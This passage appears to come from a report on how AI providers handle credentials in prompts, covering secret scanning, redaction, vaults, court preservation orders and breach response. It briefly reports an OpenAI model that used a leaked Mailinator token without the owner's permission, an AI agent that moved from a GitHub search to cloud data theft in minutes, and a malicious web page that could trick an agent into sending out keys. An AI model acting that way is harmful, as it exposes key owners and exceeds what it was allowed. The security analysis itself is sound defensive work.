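Anthropic's *Data usage*, which covers its coding agent Claude Code, describes redaction in one narrow case. After some sessions, Claude Code asks whether Anthropic may look at the transcript. If the user agrees, the program removes text that matches known patterns of API keys and tokens before uploading the transcript, but leaves file contents otherwise unchanged. The database password `sunflower` would probably stay in. Anthropic describes no such step for ordinary prompts or for transcripts that users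 send with the `/feedback` command. Providers may do more than they publish, but customers should assume that a credential gets the same treatment as any other text.

There is a decent case for doing nothing when a prompt includes a file containing a password. The customer decides what to send, and a provider acting as its processor follows instructions. The provider also cannot tell whether the password only opens a test database full of invented records. But perhaps nobody at the company decided to send the file, and the developer may never find out. The credentials may also belong to a client who had no say.

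### Objections to scanning at all

Refusing, redacting and warning all require the provider to search private text for secrets, which is a kind of access. But the provider's software already has to process every prompt for the model to answer, and OpenAI scans for abuse images even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). A credential scan doesn't give anyone new access to the text, but it does add a purpose for processing it. Under the GDPR, a provider that scans for its own purposes may become a controller, so the contract should describe the scan as part of the service. The scan can run in memory and report only the credential's type and location, without any employee reading the text.

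Software goes further when it acts on what it finds. One example is the Chinese provider MiniMax's automatic opening of links in prompts (covered in "Testing whether a provider keeps its promises"). Trying a key to see whether it works is similar. According to GitHub's *Validity checks*, GitHub does this for keys in code only if the owner enables the checks. It typically uses requests that only read data and return no personal information.

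A scanner also produces a list of matches, which could become the most valuable file the provider has. In the earlier example of a 30-day log, credentials were scattered across 30,000 of 30 million requests. A list with each value copied out once would hold about 1,600 credentials, ready to use. The provider can instead record the account, the time, the type of credential and a hash, since it does not need the values. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* lets key issuers report false alarms by sending a hash of the token instead of the token. A plain hash is safe for a long random key but not for a guessable password such as `sunflower`. For passwords, the provider should use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a key stored elsewhere, or keep no hash.

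A lawyer might add that, after a theft, a provider that knew its log held a working key and did nothing will look worse than one that never scanned for keys. However, a provider will rarely know that a key works unless it issued or tested the key. The risk is a good reason not to ignore scan results but a poor reason to avoid scanning, because a provider can hardly claim to be surprised that prompts contain credentials. A provider can limit the responsibility it takes on by publishing what it does with matches and not promising to find every key.

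### Refusing the request

A refusal would return an error instead of answering request 4. If the check runs before the request reaches the model and the log, the provider stores no copy of the file, whereas it could store up to 37 if the session continues. An error is also hard to overlook. Kenney and colleagues recommend blocking credentials in chat input and prompts and, at the same time, offering users a connector that logs in for them. They work for a company that sells such connectors, but the advice is still sensible, because a developer with no alternative may get around the block by pasting the key in two halves.

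If the provider refuses a request partway through a task, an agent that has changed three of the five files it needed to change would leave the project broken. Most agents resend the conversation with each request, so every later request would also contain the `.env` file. One match could therefore end the whole session, after the agent had retried the same text several times as if the error were temporary. The provider can reduce the damage by returning a distinct error code that gives the credential's position, so that the agent's program can remove the value from its history and continue. This works only with agents that support the code.

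Refusing requests because of false alarms also interrupts harmless work. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a provider that receives a million requests a day would refuse about 10,000 harmless ones. If the scanner mistook a commit hash for a key, the developer would have to start the session again.

Some tasks also require the model to read the credential. A developer who asks why a login fails may have copied the key with a stray space at the end, and the model can find the space only by reading the key. Security testers analyse leaked credentials as part of their work. Most tasks, however, need a working key but don't require the model to read it. The failing test is one example, because the test program reads `.env` itself and the model needs only the setting's name, `DB_PASSWORD`.

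Refusal is therefore better as a setting that customers turn on for some projects than as a default for everyone. A company that wants to block credentials can also do it earlier. McDaniel recommends hooks, small checks that run on the developer's laptop and stop a prompt before it leaves. The interruption is the same, but the company does not have to rotate a key that never left. (McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells these hooks.)

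### Redacting before the model reads the prompt

The provider could instead replace the values and let the model work on the rest. The model would read `DB_PASSWORD=[SECRET]`, and the password would stay out of the cache, the log, the answer and any code the model wrote. Redaction would probably do no harm in the case of the failing test.

Redaction can do harm when an agent acts on the altered text. Suppose the provider replaces a password from a developer's `.env` file with `[SECRET]` before the agent sees it. If the developer then asks the agent to add a setting to the file, the agent may rewrite it with `[SECRET]` in place of the password, and the company would lose that copy of the password.

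There is little evidence on how often redaction breaks things. Xia and Park measured a steep fall in success with generic redaction, but that redaction also replaced file paths, so the result overstates the effect of hiding credentials alone. A smaller comparison comes closer to measuring that effect. When the researchers kept SlotGuard's handling of paths but removed its realistic stand-ins for secrets, a small model completed 6 of 12 tasks instead of 10, though 12 tasks are too few to settle much.

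An agent that resends its history sends the real values each time, so a provider could imitate SlotGuard by replacing the stand-ins in the model's answer with those values before returning it. The agent would then work normally, while the model and the log would hold only stand-ins. A malicious web page could still trick the agent into sending the key to a stranger, and Xia and Park acknowledge that SlotGuard cannot stop that either.

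A provider that redacts a prompt has to tell the customer what it changed, whatever method it uses. Otherwise a developer may spend an afternoon debugging a login error that the redaction caused. Customers should also choose whether the provider may alter their text, since they pay to have it processed.

### Redacting only in logs

A provider can give the model the real file and remove the credentials before writing the log. The agent then works as usual, and a false alarm only makes a log entry unreadable. LangWatch's *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces* describes a service that stores records of agents' sessions for developers. By default, it replaces each credential it recognises with a `[SECRET]` marker before storage, including credentials in a `.env` file that a tool has read. LangWatch does not run the models, but it handles the same text at the same point. Its practice is therefore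 good evidence that providers could do this too, though not of how many credentials they would miss.

*NovaFabric* (2026) describes a tool that records agents' runs, redacts each record and then scans the result again. Its documented blind spots still include passwords, connection strings (the lines that programs use to reach a database) and several cloud companies' keys. The password `sunflower` would therefore remain in the record unless the user added a separate masking program.

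Redacting too much can also destroy useful evidence. An earlier paper with the same main title, *NovaFabric* (2026), found three rules that treated any string of 32 or 40 letters and digits, or any identifier in the common UUID format, as a credential. An investigator would lose the commit hashes that show which version of a program an attacker was studying. In a later test, the corrected rules each caught all 5,000 random keys and flagged none of 5,000 random hashes.

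If the marker that replaces a secret in the logs includes a keyed hash of it, misuse investigators can still see whether ten accounts used the same stolen key without seeing the key itself. Log redaction does not protect against an intruder who reads live requests, as at NEAR AI, and it does not alert the key's owner. But the objections to refusing requests and altering prompts hardly apply to it, and a provider that keeps full prompts for 30 days would need a good reason not to redact its logs.

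### Warning the customer

A warning lets the agent keep running and can alert people who can rotate the key. The provider could put the warning in the API response, but the agent's program may discard a field it does not expect, and people are unlikely to read the raw responses of a 40-request session. An email to a named security contact is more likely to work. For the `.env` file, the email would give the type of key, the file name, the time and the project. It should leave out the key, because the email would then be another copy of it.

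People ignore warnings, especially when they get too many. GitGuardian found that most leaked keys still work years later, which suggests that many owners do not act, though it is unclear how many had been warned. The provider can limit warnings by sending only one per credential, and only for strong matches. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*, GitHub raises an alert about a two-part key only if it finds both parts in the same file. Under that rule, the two Amazon lines in `.env` would trigger a notice, but an error message containing only the key ID, which gives no access by itself, would not.

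The provider can check whether its warnings work without testing the customer's key. If prompts still contain a key with the same keyed hash a month after the notice, the customer has probably not rotated it, and the provider can write to a second contact. A customer who ignores a warning is no worse off than one who never received it, and having sent the warning helps the provider in a later dispute over losses that the customer could have avoided.

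Providers should send notices on the day the key arrives. McDaniel describes an attack observed by Microsoft in which an AI agent went from searching GitHub to copying data out of a company's cloud in about five minutes. A monthly summary would come far too late to help. A notice can also reach the wrong party. If a contractor's agent sent a client's key, the contractor gets the email, and if the request came through a router, the router's operator gets it.

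### Telling the issuer

GitHub provides a precedent for reporting leaked secrets to their issuers. It scans public repositories and public JavaScript packages on npm for keys in the formats used by companies in its partner programme. When it finds a match, it sends the issuer a signed message with the key, its type and, usually, the web address where it appeared. The issuer checks the key and decides whether to revoke it, issue a new one or contact the owner. GitHub advises issuers to treat every secret it reports as public and compromised. Owners of public repositories cannot turn the reports off. According to GitHub's *Leaked a secret?*, the company notified partners of more than 1.7 million potential secrets in 2022.

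If scanning is on for a private repository, GitHub alerts the repository's administrators and the person who committed the secret, and they decide what to do.

A prompt is much more like a private repository than a public one. Anyone can read a key in public code, so reporting it to the issuer reveals nothing new, but reporting a key in a prompt would disclose something the customer had shared with the provider in confidence. Anthropic's confidentiality terms, for example, would require the customer's consent before it could write to Amazon about the `.env` file.

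Revocation is also harder to justify for a key in a prompt than for one on a public web page. Suppose revoking the cloud key would interrupt the company's service and cost it $20,000, while a thief could run up $90,000 in charges with the key. Revoking it saves money on average only if the chance of theft is above 20,000 / 90,000, or about 22%. The chance may well be that high for a key on a public web page, but it is probably far lower for one in a careful provider's log.

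Customers could consent in advance, however, and issuers have milder options than revocation. An Amazon spokesperson told Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, that the company notifies customers whose keys it knows to be exposed. It can also apply quarantine policies that reduce the risk without disrupting the customer's systems. The provider would not have to disclose the secret, because Amazon can identify a key from its ID, such as `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`, which does not give access to the account by itself.

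Reporting large numbers of exposed keys is still awkward. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes a research project that could send reports automatically to Google, OpenAI and Stripe, but Amazon, Microsoft, GitLab and PayPal had no such channel for researchers. A model provider that found 1,000 keys a day could not sensibly email Amazon about each one. Nobody outside the company could act on a report about the password `sunflower`, because the company set it.

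#### The Mailinator token

In October 2026, *OpenAI Emailed Me About a Leak I Didn't Own* (Kenst, 2026) described an email from OpenAI about a leaked API token for Mailinator, a service that provides inboxes for testing. One of OpenAI's models had found the token in a public GitHub repository and used it. Kenst owned neither the token nor the repository, but does some developer relations work for Mailinator, and OpenAI had copied Kenst in as someone who might know whom to contact there. Kenst forwarded the email, and Mailinator rotated the token.

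The email named the private Mailinator domain involved, which was enough for Mailinator to find the token. It did not repeat the token, so a misdirected email would not have leaked it again. OpenAI also seems to have had trouble finding a contact, which would happen often if providers wrote to key owners with whom they have no contract.

The case is weak evidence about how to handle secrets in prompts. The token was already public, so OpenAI did not break any customer's confidence by reporting it. OpenAI also had a stronger reason to write than a provider that merely receives a key, because its model had used the token without the owner's permission. Kenst's post is a single account, and it omits how long the token had been exposed and what the model did with it.

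### Keeping the key out of the prompt

None of these choices is needed if the model never receives the key. In a vault design, the agent has only a name or placeholder for the key. When it sends a request to an outside service, software the agent can't access adds the real key, and only for approved addresses.

Kenney and colleagues tested such a vault, made by their company Corvic AI, on September 27, 2026. They ran code in the product's isolated environment, gave it access to one service at a time, and made 16 checks whose expected results they had fixed beforehand. All 16 passed. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code had no key. They found no credential in the program's 20 environment variables or in 12 places where programs commonly store keys, and none reached three websites that send back whatever they receive.

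One connection, to an economic data service, failed for a different reason. The service expected its key in the web address, but the vault was set to put it in a header, the part of a request that carries details such as logins. The failure didn't expose anything.

The authors tested their own product in their own account, and they call the study small and not a certification. They did not test, for example, whether a service that redirects a request elsewhere could capture the key. Their results show that the design can work in one configuration. An agent that cannot see a key can still use it to delete a database. By the authors' own estimate, a vault does little about a connection with excessive rights, lowering that risk from 20 to 15 out of 25.

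Model providers now offer vaults. OpenAI's *Shell* describes "domain secrets" for commands that run on OpenAI's computers. The model sees a name such as `$API_KEY`, and a separate program adds the real value to requests sent to approved sites. OpenAI states that the values do not persist on its API servers. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a similar feature for agents that Anthropic hosts. Customers can limit each key to certain sites and to the headers of requests. Limiting keys to headers is safer because agents often assemble the rest of a request from material they are working with.

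These vaults do not work for every secret in the `.env` file. Amazon's tools use the secret key to calculate a signature for each request instead of sending the key, so a placeholder produces a wrong signature. Anthropic warns that its environment-variable vault does not work in this case. Many databases check passwords in a comparable way, so a vault might not work for `sunflower` either. The company would need a proxy that can sign requests itself, or a separate account with few rights for the agent.

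A vault also makes the provider the intended keeper of working keys, and a thief would know where to look. Anthropic's hosted agents are not eligible for zero data retention (ZDR) unless the customer runs the agents' environment. In June 2024, according to Kenney and colleagues, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their hosted apps. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes an alternative in which the user signs in on their own machine and the token never enters the isolated space where the agent works, so the model provider does not hold it.

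The company also has to remove the old file. According to the documentation of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, a credential left in a readable file such as `.env` remains available to the agent's tools even if the company uses a vault.

#### Short-lived keys

Most copies of a key that expires soon become useless without anyone having to find them. The 30-day log in the earlier example held 30,000 requests with working credentials. If those credentials had expired after an hour, at most about 42 of the requests would contain a working one at any moment.

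Short-lived tokens help least against the fastest attacks. A token valid for an hour will probably have expired before someone tests it several hours later, but it would not have stopped the five-minute attack that Microsoft observed. The agent also needs a way to get new tokens, usually a longer-lived refresh token, which must stay out of the prompt. Anthropic's vault can hold the refresh token and renew the access token automatically. When a service exchanges a stored key for a session token, however, the vault hides the key but the agent receives the session token unmasked.

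### Matching the response to the situation

The table gives a reasonable default for each case. "Opt-in" means that the customer has to choose the response.

| Situation | Refuse | Redact before the model | Redact in logs | Warn the customer | Tell the issuer | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Amazon lines in the `.env` file | Opt-in | Opt-in | Yes | Yes, once | Opt-in; key ID only | No |
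| The password `sunflower` | Opt-in | Opt-in | Yes, if the scanner finds it | Opt-in, since false alarms are common | Not possible | Only if the scanner misses it |
| The provider's own API key | Opt-in | Opt-in | Yes | Yes, at once | The provider is the issuer and can revoke the key | No |
| A random-looking string that matches no known format | No | No | Yes, with a keyed hash | No | No | Yes, outside the logs |
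| A task that needs the text of the key | No | No | Yes | Once per key | No | Only for the prompt itself |
| A customer with ZDR | Opt-in | Opt-in | Yes, for any exceptions that store text | Yes, without storing the value | Opt-in | If the customer declines scanning |
| A key that the provider's model found in public code | Not applicable | Opt-in | Yes | Yes, and the owner of the key too | Yes | No |

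## Handling court orders and government demands for stored prompts

A court can require a provider to keep prompts that it has promised to delete, and the standard contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic allow for this. In the United States, a company also has to stop deleting relevant evidence once it can expect a lawsuit. The main example is the copyright suit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, in which OpenAI had to keep months of conversations from people who had no part in the dispute.

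### The order to stop deleting

The Times alleges that ChatGPT reproduces its articles, so it wanted records of the chatbot's answers. In January 2025, it and other publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting those records. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could set aside the conversations that users wanted deleted. OpenAI had still not committed to doing so by May 13, when Wang's *Order* (2025) directed it to "preserve and segregate" all output log data that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

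Output logs include prompts because OpenAI stores conversations as pairs of prompts and answers. If a developer's agent sent a `.env` file through the API on April 20, OpenAI would normally have deleted it from its 30-day log by May 20, but the order required the company to keep it.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the deleted conversations would add nothing to the tens of billions it already retained, and that keeping everything was disproportionate given the engineering work and its users' privacy. Wang (2025) rejected the request in a second *Order* on May 16 but left OpenAI free to renew it. Wang had earlier described a hypothetical user who gets around the Times' paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If such users exist, the retained conversations would understate the copying. District Judge Sidney Stein accepted a similar inference on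 June 26, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

That reasoning applies less well to API traffic. The abuse-monitoring log expires on a schedule, so a customer with something to hide cannot choose what gets deleted. The publishers could reply that without an order, there would be almost no API text left to sample.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API traffic under ZDR.

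The parties later agreed to end the duty, and Wang approved their agreement on October 9 in a *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI could resume normal deletion as of September 26, with two exceptions. It had to keep the data it had already set aside, except requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep new logs from accounts associated with about 90 web domains, mostly small news sites, wherever the users were.

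OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was still holding some data from April to September of that year, and gave no end date. A cloud key that an American customer sent that summer could therefore remain in storage long after the 30-day retention period in OpenAI's documentation.

### What zero data retention prevented

A preservation order stops a provider from deleting data, but it cannot make the provider preserve prompts it never stored. OpenAI therefore had no stored prompts to preserve for API customers with zero data retention (ZDR). ZDR has exceptions, however, so a court could still order OpenAI to keep an uploaded project folder or a batch of requests.

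A court can sometimes require a company to start recording data. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California treated data in a server's memory as stored information and ordered the file-sharing search site TorrentSpy to keep log data that it did not normally save. Wang's order against OpenAI did not go that far, but ZDR does not protect a customer against every future order.

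With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer's own cloud account holds the prompts, so a plaintiff or investigator would normally have to send the demand to the customer. The customer also has to stop its own deletion jobs if it expects a lawsuit.

### Twenty million conversations

After the dispute over whether OpenAI had to keep conversations, the parties disagreed about handing them over. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted 20 million from consumer ChatGPT accounts, dated December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over only the matches. The publishers' own expert estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their claims, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. For the rest, OpenAI offered classifier statistics on what people use ChatGPT for.

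In a further *Order* on November 7, 2025, Wang (2025) told OpenAI to produce the whole sample after de-identifying it (removing details that could identify users). Wang later explained that unrelated conversations mattered too, because OpenAI's defence depends partly on how people use ChatGPT in general. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang considered three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order limiting what the parties may do with the evidence.

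OpenAI appealed to Stein but had to comply in the meantime. MLex's *OpenAI must turn over 20m ChatGPT conversations, US magistrate judge reiterates* (2025) quotes Wang's ruling that a party must still obey an order after filing objections. Stein upheld the orders on January 5, 2026, and rejected the argument that producing the logs would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had assumed it could control what the sample would reveal. Before preparing a sample, a provider that offers one should settle in writing whether the other side will receive the text or only search results.

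The sample contained no conversations from API customers or ChatGPT's business plans. At a hearing in May 2025, Wang had told the parties to study API logs using classifiers and other information that does not reveal the text. Business customers were therefore better protected from production than consumers, though the preservation order had covered many of them.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as recently discovered. The parties were to discuss privacy safeguards in a confidential settlement conference. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the conversations predate a filter that blocks the model from repeating protected text.

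In their July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order and had to replace more than a million in the sample as a result. They also quote Wang as saying in February that there was an "ongoing issue" about compliance. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. The dispute shows that customers cannot assume a provider deleted a prompt on schedule or preserved one when ordered to. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that, as of November 2, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial.

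### Whether removing names also removes passwords

Removing names from a log does not remove passwords or keys unless the software also looks for them. OpenAI described its removal process in two ways within three days. In the public post *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), it gave passwords as an example of what the process removes. In a letter to Wang (OpenAI, 2025), it wrote that the process was not designed to remove private text that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as confidential source code. Both statements can be true, but they don't make clear whether the process would remove a key inside a block of code. In its December brief (OpenAI, 2025), the company also cited a warning from 2006, when AOL published the searches of 650,000 unnamed users and two Times reporters identified one of them.

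The number of secrets that remain depends on the scanner. In the study of ChatGPT conversations containing code, users had supplied a secret in about 0.1% of them. Assuming that a tenth of the 20 million conversations contain code, about 2,000 would include a secret, and a scanner that found 98% of those would miss about 40.

Redacting more aggressively lowers that number but can make the evidence useless. OpenAI strengthened its redaction process and, in December 2025, produced the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January. Providers should remove credentials with a separate, precise scanner. Plaintiffs in copyright cases rarely need working passwords, so removing credentials is much easier to defend than removing ordinary words.

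In the Times case, the protective order allowed only the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and their technical consultants to see the conversations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop them copying or printing irrelevant data. A court can punish anyone who breaks such an order. But a password still works after a consultant has read it, and its owner would probably never learn that anyone had received it. The order also would not stop a thief who broke into the consultant's computer. OpenAI's brief cites a 2010 appeals court decision, *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, for the point that a protective order does not prevent the initial disclosure.

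### The Stored Communications Act

When the provider is not a party to the lawsuit, the main American limit on disclosure is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It forbids two kinds of service from revealing the contents of customers' communications, with exceptions such as the customer's consent or an emergency that threatens someone's life. The first lets people send messages, as email does. The second, a "remote computing service", offers storage or computer processing to the public. A paid model API fits the second definition fairly well, since the customer sends text and the provider processes it.

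The Stored Communications Act has no exception for subpoenas in private lawsuits. If a former business partner wants to read a company's prompts, the partner usually has to demand them from the company, which can retrieve its own data.

It is unclear whether the Stored Communications Act still covers a model provider that uses prompts for its own purposes. The act protects text held by a remote computing service only if the provider is not authorised to access it for anything beyond storage or processing. In 2024, a California appeals court held in *Snap v. Superior Court* that Snap and Meta fell outside the act because they used their customers' content for their own business. The California Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, so it is weak authority by itself.

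On that reasoning, a consumer chatbot that trains on conversations would have a weak claim to the act's protection, and an API whose provider promises not to train would have a stronger one. Abuse monitoring falls in between, for much the same reasons that make it hard to classify under the GDPR. A lawyer seeking prompts could also argue that the provider is their intended recipient, which would let it consent to disclosure under the act. Without the act's protection, a civil subpoena could reach prompts directly, though the provider would still be bound by its confidentiality clause. The Times case did not settle any of this. OpenAI was a party, and its December brief relied on discovery rules without citing the act.

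### Subpoenas, warrants and foreign demands

Investigators need more legal authority to read a prompt than to learn who sent it.

| Demand | Who approves it | What it usually reaches at a provider covered by the act |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena in a private lawsuit | A lawyer; a judge only if someone objects | Account records, but not the text of prompts |
| Government subpoena | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency | Name, payment details and connection times |
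| Order under section 2703(d) | A judge, on specific facts | Other account records, such as usage logs |
| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause | The text of prompts, responses and files |

The Stored Communications Act lets the government get some stored text without a warrant, but investigators have generally used warrants since *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court decision about email.

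Without a judge's approval, a government agency can require a provider to preserve an account's records for 90 days while the agency seeks a warrant, and can renew the request for another 90. A prompt due to expire after 30 days could therefore remain for half a year, and the customer might not know, since a court can forbid the provider to tell anyone about a demand. If the prompt contains a key to another company's cloud account, a warrant for the prompt does not by itself allow investigators to use the key to log in.

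American courts can demand prompts stored in Europe, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, wherever the servers are. Article 48 of the GDPR, however, does not recognise a foreign court's demand for personal data unless it is based on an international agreement, though the provider may have another legal ground for the transfer. A provider facing this conflict can ask the American court to narrow or cancel the demand.

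Since August 18, 2026, an EU regulation on electronic evidence has let authorities in one member state order data directly from a provider established or represented in another. The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. For services that process data, the regulation applies only if storage is a defining part of the service. It would probably cover a product that keeps a customer's files, but may not cover an API that stores nothing.

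### What to do when a demand arrives

The provider first has to check that the demand is genuine and identify its type and the accounts and dates it covers. In 2021, Apple and Meta reportedly gave customer data to hackers who had forged emergency requests from the police. Staff should therefore confirm a request using contact details they looked up themselves.

The provider should then try to narrow the order while continuing to obey it. *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan of the law firm Duane Morris) advises proposing limits by period, region or group of users, supported by records of the cost and the effect on privacy. OpenAI got Enterprise traffic excluded within two weeks, but European data stayed under the order until October. The provider should also ask for permission to mask credentials, because altering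 preserved evidence without permission can lead to sanctions. A provider that already redacts credentials before writing its logs avoids this problem, since the logs contain only the redaction markers.

Shortening the normal retention period in response to a lawsuit is risky for the same reason. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who argues that a company that cared about privacy would not collect so much data. Collecting less is good advice for a provider that is not yet facing a claim.

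The provider should copy the covered data into a separate store and let deletion continue everywhere else. Switching off the deletion job would also keep every prompt that the order does not cover for longer, in places where engineers can read it. Even the separate store grows quickly. Under an order like Wang's, which lasted 136 days, the 30,000 requests with working credentials in the earlier 30-day log example would grow to 166,000. Maatman and colleagues recommend building controls in advance that can pause deletion by user, region or product, so that an order covering 50 accounts does not stop deletion across the whole log.

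Only a few people should be able to open the separate store of prompts. OpenAI limited access to a small, audited legal and security team and allowed the store to be used only to meet legal obligations. A provider should also encrypt the store with a dedicated key and keep it out of reach of safety reviewers, training pipelines and engineers looking for test data.

The provider needs to tell customers about the order unless a court forbids it. OpenAI published its explanation on June 5, 23 days after Wang's order, and named the affected products. A notice should also give the dates and regions the order covers, and advise customers to rotate any credentials they sent in that period. Some customers will want to apply for ZDR or move sensitive projects to a product the order does not cover. If a gag order prevents a notice about a single account, the provider can still publish yearly totals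 of the demands it receives.

The provider has to resume deleting each part of the data as soon as the duty to preserve that part ends. For example, when the October stipulation released the European conversations, the order no longer gave OpenAI a reason to hold them, though it still had to keep the American ones. The provider should record which event will end each hold, name someone to watch for it, and carry out any deletion requests customers made during the hold once it ends. It should also get written confirmation that the other side's lawyers and consultants have destroyed or returned their copies, which protective orders commonly require.

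## Responding when stored prompts are stolen

A provider that discovers that stored prompts were stolen has to close the intruder's access, work out which prompts the intruder copied, search them for credentials, tell the customers, help them rotate their keys and delete the copies nobody needs. These steps overlap, and the provider should usually send customers a first warning before it finishes searching for credentials.

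### Why speed matters more for credentials

The owner of a stolen cloud key can make the thief's copy useless by rotating the key, unlike a patient whose medical file has been copied. Most of the harm therefore happens before the owner rotates the key, and each company that delays passing on news of the theft gives the thief more time to use it.

Thieves in Moore's decoy-credential study tested some keys within hours. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and used about $600,000 worth of its credits (METR, 2026; The Hacker News, 2026). Suppose a thief uses the cloud key from the `.env` file to rent $3,000 of computing a day, and nobody notices. The company loses $3,000 if it rotates the key after a day, $21,000 after a week, and $390,000 after 130 days.

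The provider does not need to be certain that a key will be misused before it warns the owner. In the earlier example, revoking the cloud key without notice would have cost the company $20,000 in interrupted service. With a warning, the owner can install the new key before switching off the old one, which might take $1,000 of engineers' time. That is worth doing to avoid a possible loss of $90,000 if the chance of misuse is above about 1.1%. The chance is well above that for a key in prompts that a thief has probably copied.

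### Together AI's test samples

Together AI disclosed on November 21, 2026, that an outsider had downloaded samples of its customers' prompts. According to Faisal, the samples came from requests to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mainly on June 24 and July 4, 8 and 14. A coding agent had committed the credential for the samples' private repository to xorl, a public GitHub project of the company's. Together AI's automated scanning found the credential and the company reverted the commit, but somebody had already copied the credential. The intruder downloaded the samples, searched them for credentials to other services and tested whether those credentials worked.

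Five of the credentials the intruder tested were decoys that alert Moore when used. If the intruder also tested a customer's real key, the only record may be in that customer's own cloud logs. When Faisal wrote on November 22, Together AI was still checking whether the samples contained any real credentials.

Faisal doesn't say when the commit or the download happened, or when the company learned of the theft. Moore's team sent its prompts between July and November, so the intruder cannot have downloaded the decoys before July. For a prompt that Together AI sampled on July 14, the public notice came 130 days later, and for one sampled on June 24, it came 150 days later. These figures are upper limits on how long the thief had the samples before the notice, because the theft may have happened some time after the sampling.

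It is also unclear how long Together AI knew. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, reports that Moore's team found signs of leaks at three or more providers, and that none of the three knew until the researchers told them. Moore did not name the providers, but Together AI is probably one, since the intruder tested Moore's decoys. If so, the company removed the credential from its code without discovering that somebody had used it.

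Together AI told the public on November 21 and promised to contact affected customers directly. It also hired a forensic firm and is working with law enforcement. Faisal mentions no report to a data protection regulator, though the company may have made one.

The company says it was authorised to collect the samples for testing. Faisal does not report who gave the authorisation, but it most likely came from a default setting. An earlier version of Together AI's *Privacy and security* describes storing prompts and responses by default, and possibly using them for "product improvements", unless an administrator turned storage off. Testing new software on real requests fits that phrase. Training was a separate setting, off by default, so a customer that refused training could still have had its prompts sampled. A developer whose agent sent a `.env` file in July had probably never seen either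 setting.

### Fireworks AI and Notion

Notion makes an application for notes and documents with a built-in AI assistant. It used Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, to run some of those models and to classify chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how their staff use the assistant. Notion (2026) published a dated record of the theft:

| Date in November 2026 | Event |
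|---|---|
| 2, evening | Fireworks tells Notion that malicious actors accessed a small set of data. Notion finds only synthetic test data in it. |
| 3, morning | Notion has disconnected its systems from Fireworks. |
| 4 | Notion deletes all its data in Fireworks' system. |
| 6 | Fireworks tells Notion that the actors may have accessed customer data. |
| 8 | Fireworks confirms the final set of affected data. |
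| 9 | Notion contacts affected customers. |
| 12 | Notion updates its public timeline. |

Notion's customers learned of the breach seven days after Notion did. A warning on November 3 would have been hard to justify, because Notion had no evidence that customers were affected. Fewer than 1% of its workspaces (the accounts that teams share) turned out to be affected, so more than 99% of the recipients would have rotated keys unnecessarily. The case for an earlier warning is stronger from November 6, when Notion knew that customer data might be involved. The three-day delay after that would matter to anyone who had pasted a live key into a chat.

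Most of the stolen transcripts were what Notion called "unattributable", meaning they had no label showing who wrote them or in which workspace. This protects a person who asked the assistant about a private matter, as long as the chat itself does not identify them. It protects a pasted cloud key much less, because the key works without the label. Notion therefore advised affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to rotate any passwords, API keys or other credentials pasted into the assistant during the incident.

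The transcripts also contained no results of tool calls. If an agent had opened the `.env` file with a tool, the file's contents would have appeared only if the model repeated them in an answer.

Customers dealt only with Notion, and many had probably never heard of its supplier, Fireworks. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the breach as the second security incident that Fireworks had disclosed.

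### Closing the access and finding what the thief copied

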